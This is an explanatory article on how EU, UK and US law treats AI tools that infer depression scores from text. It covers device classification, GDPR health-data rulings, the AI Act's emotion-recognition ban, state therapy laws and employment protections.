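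The MHRA can therefore class two programs differently even if they produce the same PHQ-9 total. If a patient fills in the questionnaire on a fixed digital form, the software only adds up nine numbers. The MHRA treats that as simple, provided that user studies show typical users can spot and check a wrong total without a calculator. If a language model estimates the total from messages, nobody can check it that way, and the regulator classes any processing with AI as complex. The exemption for easily checked sums applies to the British certificate but not the European one.

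MHRA's *Digital mental health technology* (2025) explains that manufacturers can self-certify class I devices, which carry the lowest risk, while devices in class IIa and above need an outside assessment. In the EU, Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation puts software in class IIa or higher if people use its output to decide on diagnosis or treatment. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or death. Claiming that a tool will help prevent suicide therefore strengthens the case for putting it in a higher class.

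The European Commission proposed softening Rule 11 in December 2025. A Commission official quoted by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, said the aim was to avoid high classifications for software with limited impact on patients. COCIR, an industry association, supports the aim in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* but objects that words such as "inform" and "drive" remain too open to interpretation. Those words would matter a great deal for a depression score, because a psychiatrist may treat the score as background or as the reason to change a prescription.

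Medical devices that use AI and need an outside assessment also count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Their makers will have to meet requirements including risk management, data quality and human oversight. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the "digital omnibus" of simplification laws, postponed these requirements to 2 August 2028. The Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of its requirements would apply to them only through device law. The July 2026 regulation made this change for machinery but not for medical devices.

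Bitkom, a German digital industry association, supports the move in *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026) because it would spare companies a double burden. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, would prefer more guidance and stable laws. In *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), Taylor Wessing expects the revision of the device rules to settle the matter. Until then, a developer has to plan for both sets of rules.

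### Is the score protected health data?

In the EU, a mental-health score that a language model infers from a person's text very probably counts as health data, even if the score is wrong. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing health data unless one of its exceptions applies. The regulation's definition of health data includes mental health but doesn't explicitly mention guesses that a computer makes from innocuous text. Rulings by the EU's Court of Justice largely support treating such guesses as health data.

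Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required the director of a publicly funded organisation to declare private interests, including a partner's name, for publication online. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers could deduce the director's sexual orientation from it. The Court held that Article 9 of the GDPR also covers data that reveal sensitive information indirectly.

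Later rulings went further. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that the prohibition applies regardless of whether the revealed information is correct or the company was looking for it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, although customers might have been buying for someone else, because a probable link to the customer's health was enough. None of these cases involved a language model, but their reasoning applies more easily to a tool built to estimate depression than to a pharmacy's order form. Under *Meta Platforms*, the prohibition also protects people whom the tool wrongly labels as depressed.

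Article 9 also restricts the scoring of public posts. It has an exception for data that people have "manifestly made public", but in *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the Court refused to let a company treat one public statement about sexual orientation as permission to process other data on the subject. By the same logic, a person's public post about their depression doesn't permit a company to score their other posts.

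In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a separate omnibus bill. A leaked draft would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a person's health, which could have removed inferred scores from its protection. The published proposal dropped that limit. It would add an exception for sensitive data that end up in AI systems unintentionally, but developers would have to try to keep such data out and prevent them from affecting outputs. The exception wouldn't help a tool designed to produce depression scores. The AI regulation adopted in July 2026 doesn't amend the GDPR.

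The European Parliament and Council have made it easier to test AI systems for bias by letting more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct it. The legal basis for this used to cover only the providers of high-risk systems. It now also covers their users and the makers of other AI systems, under strict safeguards and only where necessary. A European developer would therefore have difficulty citing privacy law as a reason for not publishing results by race.

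In the United States, legal protection depends mostly on who holds the data. The main federal health privacy law, HIPAA, binds insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that process data for them. HIPAA protects a symptom estimate in a clinic's records, but usually not the same estimate in a consumer app or the records that an employer keeps as an employer.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers part of this gap by acting against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023 it ordered BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million and banned the company from sharing health data for advertising. The FTC reasoned that even an email address from BetterHelp's customer list revealed that someone was seeking therapy, so it too was willing to protect inferred information. But the case relied heavily on promises BetterHelp had broken, so the FTC would find it harder to act against an app that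 promises little.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act is much closer to the European approach. It explicitly covers health information that a company infers from other data with algorithms or machine learning. A company needs consent to collect such information unless the information is necessary to provide something the consumer requested, and consumers can sue over violations. Since 2023, California's medical privacy law has also covered "inferred" mental-health conditions if the data come from an app or website that markets itself as a mental-health service. A general chatbot that infers the same conditions may fall outside the California law.

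### Does a law forbid the use?

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Violations can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Someone who read only this ban would probably conclude that an employer can't use software to look for depression in staff messages.

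The European Commission reads the ban more narrowly. Its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. This includes typing rhythm but not written text. The ban therefore covers a program that draws inferences from an employee typing more slowly, but not one that draws them from the employee writing "I can't cope".

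The word "biometric" doesn't appear in the ban. The European Commission takes it from the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system", a term the ban doesn't use, and argues that the two should have a similar scope for consistency. This reading is reasonable, since the Act uses the biometric definition where it regulates emotion recognition elsewhere. But lawmakers also justified the ban by the imbalance of power at work and in education, and an employee's messages to colleagues can be as revealing as their face. The Commission's guidelines give only one example of permitted text analysis, which concerns the style or tone of an article and is very different from assessing its author's mental health. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice could disagree with them.

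A call centre is banned from using software that infers sadness from an employee's voice. The guidelines don't make clear whether the ban still applies if the employer first transcribes the call and then scores only the words. One could argue that it does, because the text came from a voice, or that it doesn't, because the software making the inference processed only text.

The medical exception for biometric systems is narrow. The European Commission limits therapeutic uses to certified medical devices and excludes general monitoring of stress or wellbeing. It states that a system meant to detect burnout or depression at work or in education would remain prohibited, so an employer can't avoid the ban by calling the system a health programme.

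The Act's ban on social scoring might also cover some uses of text. The ban applies when a score based on people's behaviour or inferred characteristics leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. The European Commission gives the example of a labour agency that decides on support for unemployed people partly from unrelated health data, such as chronic disease or addiction. An employer who rejected applicants because of depression scores from their private social media could well fall under this ban. Whether the ban covers scores from messages sent at work is less clear, because the employer could claim that the setting is the same.

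A 2024 EU directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, forbids companies that organise work through apps from using automated monitoring systems to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state. The ban isn't limited to biometric data, so a food courier working through an app has clearer protection against having messages scored than an accountant does.

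American states have instead approached the subject by regulating therapy. Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, forbids licensed professionals to let AI "detect emotions or mental states". The ban applies whether the AI analyzes a face, a voice or a diary. It has no exception for consent or human review, although the line before it allows AI to draft treatment plans that a professional reviews and approves. The penalty for a violation can reach $10,000.

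The clause binds psychologists, social workers, counsellors and psychiatric nurses in Illinois. It doesn't bind physicians, because the definition of "licensed professional" leaves them out, so a psychiatrist may use a depression score that a psychologist is barred from using.

The act also permits professionals to analyse "anonymized data to track client progress", subject to review. This is hard to reconcile with the ban on detection. Truly anonymous data can't show which client is getting worse, so a score that can be added to a client's file must come from data that weren't anonymous. A clinic relying on this provision should ask the state regulator first. Adding up a questionnaire that the client filled in is safer, since addition doesn't detect anything and hardly counts as AI.

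A similar Nevada law from 2025 restricts therapists' use of AI to administrative tasks, forbids companies to offer AI that is specifically programmed to provide mental healthcare, and bars public schools from using AI to do the mental-health work of counsellors and psychologists. Utah chose to regulate mental-health chatbots that year rather than ban them. The chatbots must disclose that they aren't human, and their operators generally can't sell users' identifiable health information or what users type.

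California went furthest in the opposite direction to Illinois. Since January 2026, it has required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year on how they detect these thoughts, using evidence-based methods to measure them. New York also requires AI companions to have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts. Both states therefore expect chatbot companies to use software for a kind of detection that Illinois forbids psychologists to leave to software. Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) describes growing attention to the subject in the states, and a company that operates nationally will need to check each state's law before every launch.

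### One tool, three uses

The table applies these rules to the tool that estimates PHQ-9 totals from messages, with Illinois as the American state.

| Use | In the EU | In Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic's aid | Legal with certification as a medical device | Forbidden to psychologists and most other therapists, but not to physicians |
| Consumer app | Legal with explicit consent, and with certification if it claims to assess depression | Forbidden if it amounts to offering therapy; otherwise mainly a matter for the FDA and FTC |
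| Employer's monitor | Probably outside the AI Act's emotion ban, but very hard to justify under the GDPR | No outright ban, but limits from disability and discrimination law |

A European clinic has the clearest legal route to scoring patients' symptoms. The GDPR lets healthcare staff who are bound by professional secrecy process health data for diagnosis and treatment, so the law may not require separate consent to the score, though the clinic may still have an ethical duty to ask for it. Certification is the expensive part. In Illinois, a clinic's position depends on its staff. The act doesn't settle whether a psychologist who reads a score ordered by a psychiatrist in the same practice is "allowing" AI to detect a mental state.

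The legal treatment of the consumer app depends more on how it is described than on its software. A European company that sells it as a depression test needs a medical device certificate. If the company removes every reference to depression and shows users a "weekly energy level", it may avoid medical device law, even with exactly the same model. It may then also avoid the AI Act's high-risk duties, because text isn't biometric data. The GDPR would still apply if the company kept the underlying estimate, which is health data whatever the app calls it.

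The clause on detecting mental states doesn't bind an Illinois app company that employs no therapists. But the company still can't offer services "to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health unless a licensed professional conducts them, and "improve" could cover almost any wellness app. The law exempts self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy, such as a book or a meditation recording, but it's unclear whether a chatbot qualifies. Slingshot AI evidently saw a risk for its chatbot, Ash. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that people in Illinois who tried to download Ash saw a message asking them to email their legislators.

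In the EU, the AI Act's best-known ban probably doesn't apply to text, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system that escapes the Act's bans may still be illegal under the GDPR. To score staff for depression, an employer needs an exception to Article 9 of the GDPR. Consent rarely works because data protection authorities doubt that employees can freely refuse their boss. The employer can't ordinarily rely on its employment duties either, because they don't require a depression score. Regulators have punished much cruder practices. In 2020, the Hamburg data protection authority fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million after managers had kept notes on employees' private lives, including illnesses and diagnoses.

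Buying the scores from another company wouldn't remove the problem. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it. The same could apply to a depression score bought from a supplier.

From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will also treat systems that monitor or evaluate workers as high-risk, which would cover this tool. The employer would then have to tell staff about it and provide human oversight. However, the European Parliament and Council kept an exemption for systems already in use before that date, which lasts until their design changes significantly, so an employer who installs such a system in November 2027 could avoid these duties for years. Public authorities using exempt systems must comply by August 2030.

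For employees in Illinois whose employers score their messages, the strongest protection is the federal Americans with Disabilities Act. It allows employers to require medical examinations of current staff only when these are job-related and necessary for the business. Scoring someone's messages for depression may count as a medical examination even though the employee never knowingly takes a test, but the law on this is unsettled. Since January 2026, Illinois has also forbidden employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups, including people with disabilities, and has required them to tell staff when AI influences decisions such as dismissal. The state's therapy act doesn't protect these employees, because an employer who scores messages isn't offering therapy, and HIPAA doesn't protect them either.

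A 2019 ruling by the federal appeals court that covers Illinois weakens legal protection against decisions based on forecasts of future illness. In *Shell v. BNSF*, a railway had refused to hire a man because it thought his weight would lead to illness later. The court held that the disability act protects people whom an employer regards as disabled now, but not those it expects to become disabled. An employer who dismisses someone over a prediction of next year's depression could try the same defence. The employer might still lose under the rules on medical examinations or under state law, but the employee would first have to learn that a score existed.

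Most of the gaps are outside healthcare. Washington's privacy act doesn't cover people acting as employees. In the EU, the AI Act's high-risk list for education covers admissions, grading and cheating in tests. School software that scans essays for signs of suicide risk isn't clearly on that list, and the Act's ban on emotion recognition doesn't cover written text. A school using such software would still have to satisfy Article 9 of the GDPR, but it wouldn't need to prove the software's accuracy to anyone first.

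### Do strict rules block useful tools?

Developers have serious complaints about these rules. At the FDA meeting, the chief executive of Kintsugi, which screens for depression from voice recordings, described long reviews and uncertainty over who would pay for the product. Another speaker listed the costs that small companies face. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team at Dartmouth tested a therapy chatbot in a randomised trial, warned against rigid rules tied to one diagnosis, since many patients have several conditions and models change quickly. Millions of people confide in general chatbots that no device regulator has reviewed. If the rules keep tested products off the market, those people won't necessarily see a therapist, and many will keep using untested chatbots.

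Others at the meeting thought the greater danger was approval on weak evidence. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued that the FDA had previously cleared digital devices on limited evidence, and that companies might use an authorisation to defend themselves when someone was harmed. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, doubted that an understaffed agency could keep track of products that change constantly.

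On device rules, the sceptics have the better argument so far. A reviewer would ask a developer to show that scores follow real changes in the same person, that they work for different groups, and that low scores are accurate. The Ash study found serious errors at the bottom of the scale and didn't test the first two. Requiring this evidence delays a product, but without it a clinic can't learn whether the product is worth buying. Regulators could reduce the burden without lowering the standard, for example by agreeing in advance which model updates need a new review, as an existing FDA procedure allows.

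The Illinois clause is harder to defend. It would forbid a psychologist to use even a well-tested score that the client had asked for, while a company that never employs a psychologist faces no such restriction. It may also make evidence harder to collect. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would exempt research at academic medical centres if an ethics board approves it, participants give informed consent, and the AI only supplements professional care. That would help hospitals but not a psychologist in private practice. AI may already draft treatment plans if a professional reviews and approves them. A simpler change would be to apply the same rule to detecting mental states and also require the client's written consent.
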